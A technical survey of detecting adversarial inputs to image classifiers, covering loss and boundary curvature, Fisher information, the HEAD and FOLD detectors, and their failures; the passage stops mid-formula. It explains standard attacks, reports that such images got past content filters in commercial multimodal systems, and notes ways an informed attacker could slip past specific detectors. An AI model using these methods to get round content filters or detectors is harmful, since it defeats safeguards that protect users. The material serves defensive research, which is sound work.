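# Detecting adversarial inputs to neural networks from loss curvature and internal features: methods, thresholds and known failures

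## Adversarial inputs and what a detector has to do

An adversarial input is one that someone has deliberately altered to make a neural network get it wrong. Typically, an attacker changes the pixels of a photograph by amounts too small for a person to notice, and an image classifier that had labelled the photograph correctly now gives it another label, often with high confidence. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported this effect in deep networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) and named such inputs "adversarial examples". They also found that an input built to cause an error in one network tends to cause errors in others, even networks trained on different data, which researchers now call transferability.

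Nobody has solved the problem of adversarial inputs. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) ran a years-old attack on publicly available image models, then showed the resulting images to commercial systems such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. In hundreds of attempts to disguise a person's identity or evade a content filter, the images succeeded 22 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the task and system.

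A detector is one response to adversarial inputs. It leaves the network unchanged, computes a number for each input, and rejects inputs whose number looks suspicious.

### Small changes, and how to measure them

The original input $x$ is an image stored as a list of numbers between 0 and 1. Its correct class is $y$, and the network predicts the class $f(x)$. A changed input $x'$ is adversarial if $f(x') \neq y$ and the distance $\lVert x' - x \rVert$ is small. An attack is targeted if it aims for a particular wrong class $t$, and untargeted if any wrong class will do.

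The distance is a norm, a measure of the size of the change. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, list the three in common use. $L_0$ counts the pixels that changed, $L_2$ is the Euclidean length of the change, and $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any single value. They add that none matches human perception perfectly.

The choice of norm matters because two changes that are both hard to see can differ tenfold in $L_2$ length. CIFAR-10, a standard test collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 values per image. A common $L_\infty$ limit for these images is 8/255, about 3 percent of the brightness range. An attack that moves every value by the full allowance produces an $L_2$ change of $\sqrt{3072} \times 8/255 \approx 1.74$. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, instead looked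 for the smallest $L_2$ change that would mislead an undefended CIFAR-10 network, and the mean was 0.17.

### Features, logits, loss and gradient

A classifier passes its input through a series of layers. The numbers it computes in the inner layers are its features. The last layer produces the logits, one raw score $z_k$ per class, and a function called softmax turns these into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_c e^{z_c}}$$

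With three classes and logits of 4, 2 and 1, the probabilities are 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, and the network predicts the first class. The loss measures how poorly the network's output matches a given label. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to that label. In this example, it is 0.17 if the label is the first class and 2.17 if it is the second.

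An attacker holds the network's weights fixed and adjusts the input to increase the loss, whereas training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on fixed data. The attacker uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, $\nabla_x L$, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as each pixel brightens. Backpropagation, which training already uses, computes this gradient in a single backward pass, so it takes very little computation.

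The decision boundary is the set of points where the predicted class changes. To mislead the network, an attacker must move $x$ across this boundary.

### Four standard attacks

The fast gradient sign method takes one step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, move every value by the same amount $\epsilon$, up or down according to the sign of its gradient:

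$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x, y))$$

The fast gradient sign method works because many small changes add up. If a score is a weighted sum of the 268,203 values in a 299 × 299 colour image, and every weight has magnitude 0.01, changing each value by 0.007 in the direction that raises the score increases it by about 19. Random changes of the same size would shift the score by roughly 0.04, because most of them cancel out. On handwritten digits, with $\epsilon = 0.25$ (the size of the change to each pixel), the method made one of Goodfellow and colleagues' networks misclassify 89.4 percent of images, at an average confidence of 97.6 percent. The attack is fast but crude, and does not search for the smallest change that would cause an error.

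Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats that step. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) started from a random point within distance $\epsilon$ of $x$, took a small signed-gradient step, moved the result back inside the allowed region if it had left, and repeated this until the loss stopped rising. The final losses from 100,000 random starting points around the same image were close together. They took this as evidence that an attacker using only gradients will rarely do much better. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack, and Zhang and colleagues used it.

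*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) looks for the nearest point on the decision boundary. For a linear classifier with two classes, $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$, the sign of the score $f(x)$ gives the class, and the smallest change that reaches the boundary is $r = -f(x)\,w / \lVert w \rVert^2$. With $w = (3, 4)$, $b = -5$ and $x = (3, 4)$, the score is 20 and the change is $(-2.4, -3.2)$, which has length 4. This lands exactly on the boundary, so the method lengthens the change by 2 percent, which brings the score to −0.4. For a real network, it treats the network as linear around the current point, takes the step, and repeats until the label flips. On digits and CIFAR-10, the changes were roughly a fifth the size of those from the fast gradient sign method.

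The Carlini-Wagner attack also wants the smallest change, but finds it by optimisation. For a target class $t$ and logits $Z$, it minimises

$$\lVert x' - x \rVert_2^2 + c \cdot \max\left( \max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa \right)$$

The second term falls as the target's logit rises relative to the largest other logit, and stops falling once the target leads by $\kappa$. A binary search picks the smallest weight $c$ for which the attack succeeds. Carlini and Wagner set $\kappa$ to 0 by default, so the term doesn't reward any lead beyond what misclassification requires. A larger $\kappa$ produces a more confident error but requires a larger change to the image. They use logits rather than probabilities because, near a clean image, a wrong class's probability is so close to zero that its gradient almost vanishes.

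DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack with $\kappa = 0$ stop just past the decision boundary. PGD in its usual form keeps raising the loss long after the label has changed, so its inputs end up deep inside the wrong class. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes most existing attacks as producing inputs that are either abnormally close to the boundary or classified with abnormally high confidence. Inputs close to the boundary change label again when a little random noise is added. PGD's inputs can be detected by a gap between the top logit and the rest that clean inputs seldom have.

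Either oddity makes an attack easy to catch, but a detector built around one can miss the other. Both come from the attack's stopping rule, which the attacker chooses, so they can design one that aims for errors with ordinary confidence at an ordinary distance from the boundary.

### Scores, thresholds and error rates

A detector consists of a score and a threshold. Its false positive rate is the share of clean inputs it rejects, and its detection rate is the share of adversarial inputs it rejects. Here are three hypothetical detectors, each tested on 1,000 clean and 1,000 adversarial inputs.

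| Detector | Clean inputs rejected | Adversarial inputs rejected | Correct decisions, of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 200 | 1,200 |
| B | 700 | 900 | 1,200 |
| C | 10 | 700 | 1,690 |

Detectors A and B are both right 60 percent of the time. A detects 20 percent of attacks with no false positives. B detects 90 percent, but its false positive rate of 70 percent is too high for any working service. For this reason, Carlini and Wagner's 2017 study of detectors asks researchers to stop reporting accuracy alone and to give the detection rate at a false positive rate of 1 percent. Detector C detects 70 percent of attacks at that false positive rate.

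Many papers instead report the AUC, the probability that a random adversarial input gets a more suspicious score than a random clean one. If three clean inputs score 1, 2 and 4 and two adversarial inputs score 3 and 5, the adversarial input scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5. The AUC is useful for comparing scores before choosing a threshold, but it doesn't show how many attacks a detector catches at a false positive rate that users would tolerate.

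The operator ultimately cares about how the network and the detector perform together. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) treats the pair as one classifier with an extra output, "reject". An attack succeeds only if the system accepts the perturbed image and labels it wrongly, so the defence can succeed by either rejecting the image or labelling it correctly. Rejecting a clean image counts as an error, which rules out a defence that rejects everything.

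The definition is also worst-case, so the system is robust on an image only if it rejects or correctly labels every perturbed version within the allowed distance. A detector may catch 99 of the 100 perturbations a researcher tried and still fail on that image if an attacker can find the hundredth.

### What the attacker knows

How hard the attacker will look for it depends on what the attacker knows. Carlini and Wagner (2017) test detectors at three levels of knowledge:

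- None ("zero-knowledge"). The attacker has the network but is unaware that there is a detector. This is an oblivious attack.
- Partial ("limited-knowledge"). The attacker knows which kind of detector is in place and how its owner trained it, but has neither its parameters nor the exact training data. The way in is transferability: train a copy of the detector on other data, defeat the copy, and try the same inputs on the original.
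- Full ("perfect-knowledge"). The attacker has the detector's parameters too, and searches for an input that misleads the network and passes the detector at once.

Attacks at the second and third levels are adaptive because they take the detector into account. The oblivious attack, at the first level, is the easiest test to run. A detector that fails it will also fail at the other levels, but passing it is less informative than passing the others.

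### Why anyone tried detection, and what detectors look for

Researchers turned to detection because it proved difficult to build a network that classifies adversarial inputs correctly. Carlini and Wagner judged in 2017 that no published defence could do this. The most durable method is adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked inputs, but its results are modest. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues kept 46 percent accuracy under their strongest attack. Tramèr put the best figure in 2021 at about 79 percent, for $L_\infty$ changes of up to 4/255 and without extra training data. Adversarial training can also take up to fifty times as much computation as ordinary training, according to *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020). Detecting that an image has been altered looked easier than classifying it correctly, and many detectors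 can be added to an existing network.

An adversarial input is defined only by its short distance from a clean input and the wrong label the network gives it. A detector needs some further property that adversarial inputs share and clean ones lack. After defeating ten early detectors, Carlini and Wagner concluded that nobody had yet found such a property intrinsic to adversarial inputs. Detectors based on loss curvature and internal features rest on two hypotheses about where to find one.

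One is that adversarial inputs lie where the loss surface has an unusual shape. Treat the loss as a function $\ell$ of the input alone. For a small change $r$,

$$\ell(x + r) \approx \ell(x) + r^{T} \nabla_x \ell(x) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, r^{T} H r$$

where $H$, the input Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives and records how sharply the loss bends in each direction. In trained image classifiers, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues report, the loss is nearly flat in most directions and strongly curved in a few, and the curved directions tend to be the ones open to attack. *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017) turned a related observation into an early detector. Near natural images the decision boundary had negative average curvature, and the sign of the curvature separated natural images from perturbed ones.

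One objection to this hypothesis is that a linear classifier has a perfectly flat boundary and still has adversarial inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues used their one-step attack on a linear model that told 3s from 7s, and raised its error rate from 1.6 percent to 99 percent. They thought deep networks were vulnerable for the same reason, because they are too close to linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) later tested this directly and found the opposite, with more non-linearity along the attack's direction than along a random one. This supports the hypothesis, but only as an observation about the networks tested. As Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues point out, how easy an input is to attack depends on its distance from the boundary, whatever the boundary's shape.

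The other hypothesis is that an adversarial input's features may not resemble those of the class the network predicts. If a network labels a picture of a cat "dog", the picture's features must lead to "dog", but they need not look like the features of actual dogs. In *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017) expected an adversarial input to leave its true class's region in the last hidden layer and move towards the wrong class's region without quite reaching it. They measured how densely the predicted class's training examples surround the input in that layer, and treated a low density as suspicious. They noted that this method can miss an adversarial input that gets very near the wrong class's region. *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods* (2021) groups this method with later detectors, including some that fit a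 Gaussian distribution to each class's features.

The two ideas are compatible. *Attack-Agnostic Adversarial Detection* (2022) combines a score for the curvature of the loss surface with a score for how far an image departs from ordinary data.

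## Scoring an input by curvature

Papers on adversarial inputs use "curvature" for three quantities, and a finding about one need not hold for the others. Input-space curvature, given by the Hessian of the loss with respect to the input, is how sharply the loss bends as the pixels change while the weights stay fixed. Weight-space curvature is how sharply the loss bends as the weights change while the input stays fixed. Boundary curvature is how sharply the decision boundary bends, and it can be zero even where the loss bends sharply.

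A logistic classifier, which separates two classes with a single weighted sum, is simple enough to work out all three. It gives the first class the probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + b)}}$$

For logistic regression with cross-entropy loss, the Hessian of the loss with respect to the input is $p(1-p)\,ww^T$, where $p$ is the predicted probability. Its only nonzero eigenvalue is $p(1-p)\lVert w \rVert^2$. For the Hessian with respect to the weights, with $b$ held fixed, the only nonzero eigenvalue is $p(1-p)\lVert x \rVert^2$. The decision boundary $w \cdot x + b = 0$ is a plane, so its curvature is 0. If $\lVert w \rVert = 10$ and an input of length 20 lies on the boundary, the input-space eigenvalue is 25 and the weight-space eigenvalue is 100.

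### The input Hessian

For a direction $v$ of length 1, $v^T H v$ is the second derivative of the loss along $v$, or its curvature in that direction. The largest eigenvalue of $H$ is the maximum curvature over all directions. The trace, the sum of all the eigenvalues, equals the number of dimensions times the average curvature over random directions. If the Hessian for a CIFAR-10 image has one eigenvalue of 25 and 3,071 zeros, the loss curves sharply in one direction, but the average over random directions is only 0.008, so a few random probes would measure almost no curvature.

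The full matrix for a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 × 3,072 entries, about 9.4 million. Most methods avoid building it and compute only its product with a chosen vector, which takes two gradients:

$$Hv \approx \frac{\nabla \ell(x + hv) - \nabla \ell(x)}{h}$$

Here $h$ is a small step. Power iteration finds the eigenvalue of largest magnitude by repeatedly multiplying a random vector by $H$ and rescaling it to length 1 until its direction stops changing, except possibly in sign. Hutchinson's method estimates the trace by averaging $v^T H v$ over vectors $v$ whose entries are randomly +1 or −1.

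There is a second shortcut, which also explains why a detector can compute curvature without knowing the correct class. Let $J$ be the matrix whose $k$-th row is the gradient of logit $z_k$ with respect to the input. For the cross-entropy loss, the chain rule gives

$$H = J^T\left(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^T\right)J + \sum_k (p_k - y_k)\,\nabla_x^2 z_k$$

where $y_k$ is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the rest. The label appears only in the sum on the right. The Gauss-Newton approximation drops that sum and keeps the first term, which depends on the network's probabilities and gradients but on no label.

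For many networks, the Gauss-Newton matrix equals the input Hessian at almost every input. A ReLU layer replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone, so a network built from ReLU and other piecewise linear layers is itself piecewise linear. Inside each piece, every logit is a linear function of the pixels, so its second derivatives are zero, and so is the sum that the Gauss-Newton matrix leaves out. The exceptions are inputs exactly on a boundary between pieces, which make up a vanishing share of the input space.

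The first term also has a useful reading. Write $g_k$ for the gradient of logit $k$ and $\bar g = \sum_k p_k g_k$ for their average, weighted by probability. The trace is then

$$\sum_k p_k \lVert g_k - \bar g \rVert^2$$

For a ReLU network, the curvature of the loss is the variance of the logit gradients, so it can't be negative, and it is large only when the network assigns substantial probability to several classes whose gradients differ. With ten classes, at most nine of the Hessian's 3,072 eigenvalues are nonzero. Ten backward passes give the logit Jacobian $J$, and the eigenvalues can then be computed exactly from a ten-by-ten matrix, without random vectors.

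The pointwise Hessian of a ReLU network is exact, but it does not capture the edges between linear pieces, even when several are very close to the point. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, chose a finite step $h$ for this reason. The difference between gradients at two points a step apart includes the effect of every edge crossed between them, so it measures curvature over a neighbourhood rather than at a single point. The two methods can give quite different numbers for the same image, and a finite-step curvature score means little without the value of $h$.

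### Why a confident error looks flat

The logistic model also shows what a curvature score responds to. Keep $\lVert w \rVert = 10$ and move the input away from the boundary:

| Probability of the predicted class | Distance from the boundary | Largest eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 25 |
| 0.99 | 0.46 | 0.99 |
| 0.9999 | 0.92 | 0.01 |

Every row uses the same model, with the same flat boundary. The eigenvalue falls by a factor of 2,500 only because the input has moved away from the boundary and the probability has saturated. Networks with more classes behave similarly. As one probability approaches 1, every entry of $\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^T$ approaches zero, and so does the curvature unless the gradients grow to compensate.

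A high curvature score is partly a sign that the input is close to the decision boundary. Images from DeepFool and from the Carlini-Wagner attack with $\kappa = 0$ should therefore score much higher than clean images that the network classifies confidently. An input that PGD has pushed to 99.99 percent confidence in the wrong class can score as low as any clean photograph, and a detector that rejects only high curvature would then accept it. The same detector would reject clean images that are hard for the network to classify, since they also lie near the boundary.

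In the logistic model with fixed weights, the curvature depends only on $p$, so thresholding the model's confidence gives the same detector and requires only a forward pass. In a deep network, the gradients vary from image to image, so curvature can provide information that confidence doesn't. Measuring how much it adds requires a comparison with a detector that uses confidence alone.

### HEAD

Cheng, Hussein and colleagues built HEAD (Hessian and Eigen-decomposition-based Adversarial Detection), a complete detector based on the input Hessian, in *Attack-Agnostic Adversarial Detection*. HEAD computes 45 numbers for each image and treats adversarial inputs as anomalies. They fit it to clean images only, so it needs no examples of attacks.

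Thirteen of HEAD's features measure curvature. One comes from the Hessian of the loss with respect to the input, and the rest come from Hessians with respect to the outputs of ReLU layers inside the network. HEAD reduces each matrix's millions of entries to one number by summing their absolute values. Cheng and colleagues use the Gauss-Newton matrix in place of the Hessian because it is much faster to compute. They compared the two on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and found a strong correlation. On a ReLU network, the two should agree up to rounding.

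The remaining 32 numbers are computed without the network. Principal component analysis finds the directions in which the training images vary most and least, and HEAD keeps the 32 with the least variation. Clean images hardly differ from one another along these directions, so a faint perturbation can stand out. Suppose the clean images have variance $\lambda$ along one of them, and an attack adds a change of length $\delta$ that is independent of the image. The variance of the attacked images along that direction is then at most $\lambda + \delta^2$. With $\lambda = 0.001$ and $\delta = 1$, that is up to 1,001 times the clean variance. The variance reaches this maximum only if the whole change points along that direction, but Cheng and colleagues found that one-step attacks came much closer to the bound than random noise did.

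HEAD turns 45 numbers into one score with either a kernel density estimator or a one-class support vector machine. The estimator measures how many clean training images have similar numbers and treats a low density as suspicious. The support vector machine fits a boundary around the clean images. The two gave nearly identical results on CIFAR-10, 0.949 and 0.947.

Cheng and colleagues tested the detector against eight attacks on VGG16, an image classifier. Three attacks had an $L_\infty$ limit of 8/255: PGD with ten steps, the fast gradient sign method, and the basic iterative method, which resembles PGD. DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner had an $L_2$ limit of 1. SparseFool and the one-pixel attack change only a few pixels, and AutoAttack combines several strong attacks. In a second test, they made the adversarial images on a different network, ResNet18, and ran the same detector on them. The table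 gives the AUC of the detector's density-based version on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | Images made on VGG16 | Images made on ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Fast gradient sign method | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Basic iterative method | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| DeepFool | 0.846 | 0.590 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.943 | 0.883 |
| SparseFool | 0.986 | 0.970 |
| One-pixel | 0.825 | 0.881 |
| AutoAttack | 0.989 | 0.988 |
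| All eight | 0.949 | 0.914 |

The overall AUC was 0.897 on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, and 0.946 on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. HEAD beat the other anomaly detectors overall on all three datasets, including two that used features designed for adversarial inputs, Mahalanobis distance and local intrinsic dimensionality. But on CIFAR-100 its AUC for DeepFool was 0.733, against 0.816 for the better Mahalanobis version. None of the comparisons used plain confidence as a detector.

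HEAD separates PGD's images almost perfectly but does much worse on DeepFool's, which is the reverse of what high curvature alone would predict. PGD's images lie deep inside the wrong class, where curvature should be low, while DeepFool's lie near the boundary, where it should be high. There are two likely reasons for this result. A density estimator flags unusual values in either direction, so it flags abnormally low curvature too. The 32 pixel features also respond to the size of the change, which is usually much larger for an $L_\infty$ attack at 8/255 than for DeepFool.

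Cheng and colleagues tested the detector with parts removed and found that the pixel features matter a great deal. These features, which are computed without the network, gave an AUC of 0.885 on their own, slightly better than the 0.860 from the curvature features alone. Adding the input Hessian's single number to the pixel features raised the AUC to 0.936, and adding the Hessians of the inner layers raised it to 0.949, so the input Hessian accounts for about four-fifths of the gain from curvature. These figures are averages over the eight attacks, so they don't show which features catch which attack.

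The AutoAttack figure deserves less weight than the others. The attack's budget was 0.3, nearly ten times the 8/255 used for the other $L_\infty$ attacks, and it allowed each pixel to change by up to 30 percent of the brightness range. Cheng and colleagues suggest that combined attacks leave more traces, but the larger budget is a simpler explanation for the figure.

On DeepFool images made on ResNet18, HEAD does little better than guessing, with an AUC of 0.590 on CIFAR-10 and 0.530 on CIFAR-100. This fits the logistic example. An image that has barely crossed ResNet18's boundary may be far from VGG16's, so VGG16 may respond to it as it would to a clean image and may even label it correctly. The AUCs combine transferred images that VGG16 misclassified with those it labeled correctly, though only the misclassified ones would harm a user.

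Ordinary noise also makes HEAD less accurate. Cheng and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the clean test images and measured how well HEAD distinguished them from adversarial ones. The AUC fell from 0.949 without added noise to 0.867 at a standard deviation of 8/255 and 0.784 at 32/255. A service that receives grainy photographs should therefore expect more false positives than the AUC of 0.949 implies.

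Cheng and colleagues do not report detection rates at a fixed false positive rate in the paper or its appendix. At a low false positive rate, detection could be much worse than the AUC suggests. If the clean and adversarial scores followed two bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.949 would correspond to a detection rate of about 49 percent at a false positive rate of 1 percent, and DeepFool's AUC of 0.846 to about 19 percent. Real scores may not have that shape, so HEAD may do better or worse. Cheng and colleagues also searched over kernels and settings and reported the best result. They describe no separate data for making that choice, so the reported AUCs may be somewhat optimistic for unseen attacks.

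All eight attacks were oblivious, meaning the attacker did not know about HEAD. Cheng and colleagues did not test two attacks that an informed attacker could try. The obvious one against the pixel features is to remove each step's component along the 32 monitored directions, which leaves 3,040 of the 3,072 dimensions free. Against the curvature features, the attacker would aim for errors with ordinary confidence.

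### Fisher information, over inputs and over weights

Some detectors use Fisher information, a statistical measure of how strongly a probability distribution changes when some quantity changes. Everything depends on which quantity. Taken with respect to the input, the Fisher information matrix of a classifier is

$$F = \sum_k p_k\, (\nabla_x \log p_k)(\nabla_x \log p_k)^T$$

Because $\nabla_x \log p_k = g_k - \bar g$, this is the Gauss-Newton matrix $J^T(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^T)J$. A detector based on it is therefore an input-curvature detector and has the same weakness on confident errors. In the statistical view, if the input changes by a small $r$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the network's old and new probabilities (a measure of how far apart two distributions are) is about $\tfrac{1}{2} r^T F r$, so a large eigenvalue means that a small change in the image can cause a large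 change in the output.

*The Adversarial Attack and Detection under the Fisher Information Metric* (Zhao, Fletcher and colleagues, 2018) uses this matrix's leading eigenvector as the direction of a one-step attack and its eigenvalues as the features of a detector. *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks by Suppressing the Largest Eigenvalue* (Shen, 2019) retrains the network with a loss that penalises the largest eigenvalue, which makes the network harder to mislead but doesn't detect adversarial inputs.

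Martin and Elster (2019), in *Inspecting adversarial examples using the Fisher information*, differentiate with respect to the weights instead. They reason that training has adjusted the weights to suit ordinary data, so an input that still carries a lot of information about the weights is unusual. The full Fisher information matrix $F$ has a row and a column for every weight, and even a small network has around a million, so they reduce it to a single number. This is either the trace or $v^T F v$, where the direction $v$ is the gradient of the predicted class's log-probability. They also merge all the other classes into one, so that computation time grows only in proportion to the number of weights.

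The tests used three networks and a ten-step version of the fast gradient sign method with momentum. Depending on the version of the score, the AUC was 0.92 to 0.94 on handwritten digits, 0.82 to 0.86 on Fruits-360, a set of fruit and vegetable photographs in 116 classes, and only 0.77 to 0.79 on CIFAR-10. The tests included failed attacks, and on the digits the network still labelled 52.5 percent of the attacked images correctly. On CIFAR-10 the attack cut accuracy from 92.7 to 0.2 percent, so the weak result there was measured mostly on successful attacks.

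The saturation problem remains when the Fisher matrix is computed over weights instead of pixels. The matrix still has $\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^T$ in the middle, and only the gradients on either side change. In the logistic model, its eigenvalue $p(1-p)\lVert x \rVert^2$ shrinks as confidence grows, just as the input-space eigenvalue does.

Recent work on out-of-distribution inputs, which come from classes the network never trained on, runs into the same problem and offers a partial remedy. In *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Park, Jung and colleagues (2026) measured weight-space curvature for a network trained on CIFAR-10. The largest eigenvalue was 203 on CIFAR-10 images, 1,228 on similar-looking images from other classes, and 3,417 on very different images, such as house numbers and textures.

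The weight-space Hessian requires too much computation to evaluate for every input, so their detector, FOLD, uses the Hessian with respect to the features of the last hidden layer. Only a linear layer separates these features from the logits, so the Hessian is exactly $W^T(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^T)W$, where $W$ is that layer's weight matrix. Computing its trace takes hardly longer than an ordinary prediction. Park and colleagues noticed that this curvature vanishes when the feature vector $h$ is long, because long features produce large logits and saturated probabilities. They therefore replace $h$ with $h / \lVert h \rVert^{\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 sets how much of the length to remove.

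On CIFAR-10, removing all of the influence of the feature vector's length raised the AUC from 0.897 to 0.925. On ImageNet-200, a harder set of photographs in 200 classes, removing part of it raised the AUC from 0.878 to 0.887, but removing all of it cut the AUC to 0.622, because there the length helps to separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. These tests used unfamiliar inputs that nobody had optimised to mislead the network. An attacker can also raise confidence by turning the feature vector towards the wrong class, which rescaling its length can't undo.

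### Curvature of the decision boundary

A detector can also measure the boundary itself, which avoids the dependence on saturated probabilities. Let $F(x) = z_i(x) - z_j(x)$ be the logit of the predicted class minus that of a rival (from here on $F$ is this difference, not the Fisher matrix). The boundary between the two classes is where $F = 0$. To measure its bend in a direction $v$ that runs along it, slice it with the plane that contains $v$ and the gradient $\nabla F$. The slice is a curve, and its curvature is the normal curvature

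$$\kappa(x, v) = \frac{v^T H_F\, v}{\lVert v \rVert^2\, \lVert \nabla F(x) \rVert}$$

where $H_F$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $F$. If $F(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}(\lVert x \rVert^2 - r^2)$, the boundary is a sphere of radius $r$, $H_F$ is the identity, the gradient has length $r$, and the formula gives $1/r$ as it should.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, in *Empirical study of the topology and geometry of deep networks* (2018), computed these curvatures for two small networks at the boundary points nearest to 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The negative average curvature near natural images came from a few directions, and the boundary was almost flat in all the others. Different images shared many of these curved directions. The team collected 200 shared directions from 100 training images, then measured what share of a perturbation's length lay in the subspace they span. The share was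 60 to 64 percent for adversarial perturbations and 25 percent for random ones.

The negative average is what makes detection possible. An adversarial input that has just crossed the boundary faces the same surface from the other side. The predicted class and its rival have swapped places, so $F$ changes sign and the average curvature turns from negative to positive. *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, the 2017 preprint of the same study, gives the procedure:

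1. Find the predicted class, and form $F$ for each rival class.
2. Draw random directions of length 1, and remove from each the part that points along $\nabla F$.
3. Compute the normal curvature in each direction, using only products of $H_F$ with vectors.
4. Average over all directions and rivals, and reject the input if the average exceeds a threshold.
5. For a rejected input, return the rival with the highest curvature as the likely correct label.

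Strictly, the curvature should be measured at the nearest point on the decision boundary. The procedure measures it at the input instead, which avoids searching for that point but assumes the input is close enough to it.

The preprint is inconsistent about the sign of the average curvature near natural images. The text gives it as negative, but a table gives it as positive for 97 percent of the images on one network and 94 percent on the other. The conference version repeats that the bias is negative and adds that the sign depends on the choice of normal vector. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, also found mostly negative average curvature near natural images, using a convention in which a boundary that bows inward towards the image has positive curvature. Reversing the subtraction in $F$ flips every sign, so it is safest to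 check the sign on clean images before choosing a threshold. The preprint's pseudocode also marks the input as unperturbed in both branches of its final test, which must be a misprint.

The second derivatives are a bigger problem because the detection experiment used GoogLeNet, CaffeNet and VGG-19, which all have ReLU layers. VGG-19's logits are piecewise linear, so its $H_F$ is zero almost everywhere, and software that differentiates exactly would return a curvature of zero for every image. CaffeNet and the original GoogLeNet also contain a smooth normalisation step, so their exact second derivatives may not be zero. Paiton and colleagues report that the earlier team avoided this problem by using finite differences. On a piecewise linear network, the resulting score measures how often and how sharply the linear pieces meet within a step of length $h$, so it depends on $h$. Paiton and colleagues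 instead trained networks from scratch with smooth activation functions, for which the second derivatives exist everywhere.

Paiton and colleagues checked older curvature formulas on spheres, whose curvature is known. Both versions of Fawzi and colleagues' study remove the gradient direction with $P = I - \nabla F\, \nabla F^T$, which is a projection only if the gradient has length 1. On a ten-dimensional sphere of radius 10, where every curvature should be 0.1, the version without normalisation was off by about 150,000 on average. Dividing $\nabla F\, \nabla F^T$ by $\lVert \nabla F \rVert^2$ fixes this. Paiton and colleagues also fault an older normalised formula, but its errors exactly match those from counting the zero eigenvalue along the gradient as a real curvature, so dropping that eigenvalue should be enough. They acknowledge that the earlier experiments may still have computed the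 right values.

The 2017 team tested the detector on ImageNet photographs perturbed with DeepFool. With the best threshold, it was more than 95 percent accurate on GoogLeNet. With the threshold at zero, it recovered the correct label for 92 percent of the perturbed images on GoogLeNet, 88 percent on CaffeNet and 74 percent on VGG-19. Few detectors provide a corrected label. But choosing the best threshold requires knowing which images were perturbed, and a detector with 95 percent accuracy can still have a false positive rate far above 1 percent.

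The team then multiplied the same perturbations by 2 and by 5, and accuracy fell each time. They attribute this to the method's reliance on local geometry, since curvature measured well past the boundary gives little information about the boundary itself. They suggest combining the method with detectors that do better on larger changes. An attacker could exploit this weakness by enlarging the perturbation, which requires no knowledge of the detector's internals. DeepFool's perturbations are so small that doubling one usually leaves it invisible. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (Jetley, Lord and Torr, 2018) gives a reason to expect that a longer step will still mislead the network. In its second-order model of the boundary, longer steps along a positively curved direction move the image further into the target class, while steps along flat directions hardly affect the class.

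*A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) measures how much random noise must be added to an input before only 70 percent of its noisy copies keep their label. Adversarial inputs reached this point with much less noise than natural ones, which the paper treats as strong evidence that they lie inside cones or other highly curved regions. But they may only be close to the boundary. An input just past a perfectly flat boundary would keep its label in only slightly more than half of its noisy copies, so it would also fall below 70 percent. Adversarial inputs that keep their label less than half the time under very little noise would be better evidence for curvature.

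Paiton and colleagues' measurements are evidence against the idea that adversarial inputs lie in isolated pockets. For every CIFAR-10 test image they examined, they found more than 50 perpendicular directions in which the boundary was close. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly from one direction to the next. The boundary curved more in these directions than in random ones, which supports using curvature as a signal. However, 50 directions and their combinations give an attacker many places to look for an error with ordinary curvature.

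### Low curvature and robust training

If sharp curvature helps an attacker, a flatter network should be harder to attack. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues made this precise for a loss that is well approximated by a quadratic. Let $g$ be the gradient at the input, $c$ the rise in loss that would flip the label, and $\nu$ the largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian. The smallest perturbation $r^*$ that misleads the network then satisfies

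$$\lVert r^* \rVert \geq \frac{\lVert g \rVert}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1 + \frac{2\nu c}{\lVert g \rVert^2}} - 1\right)$$

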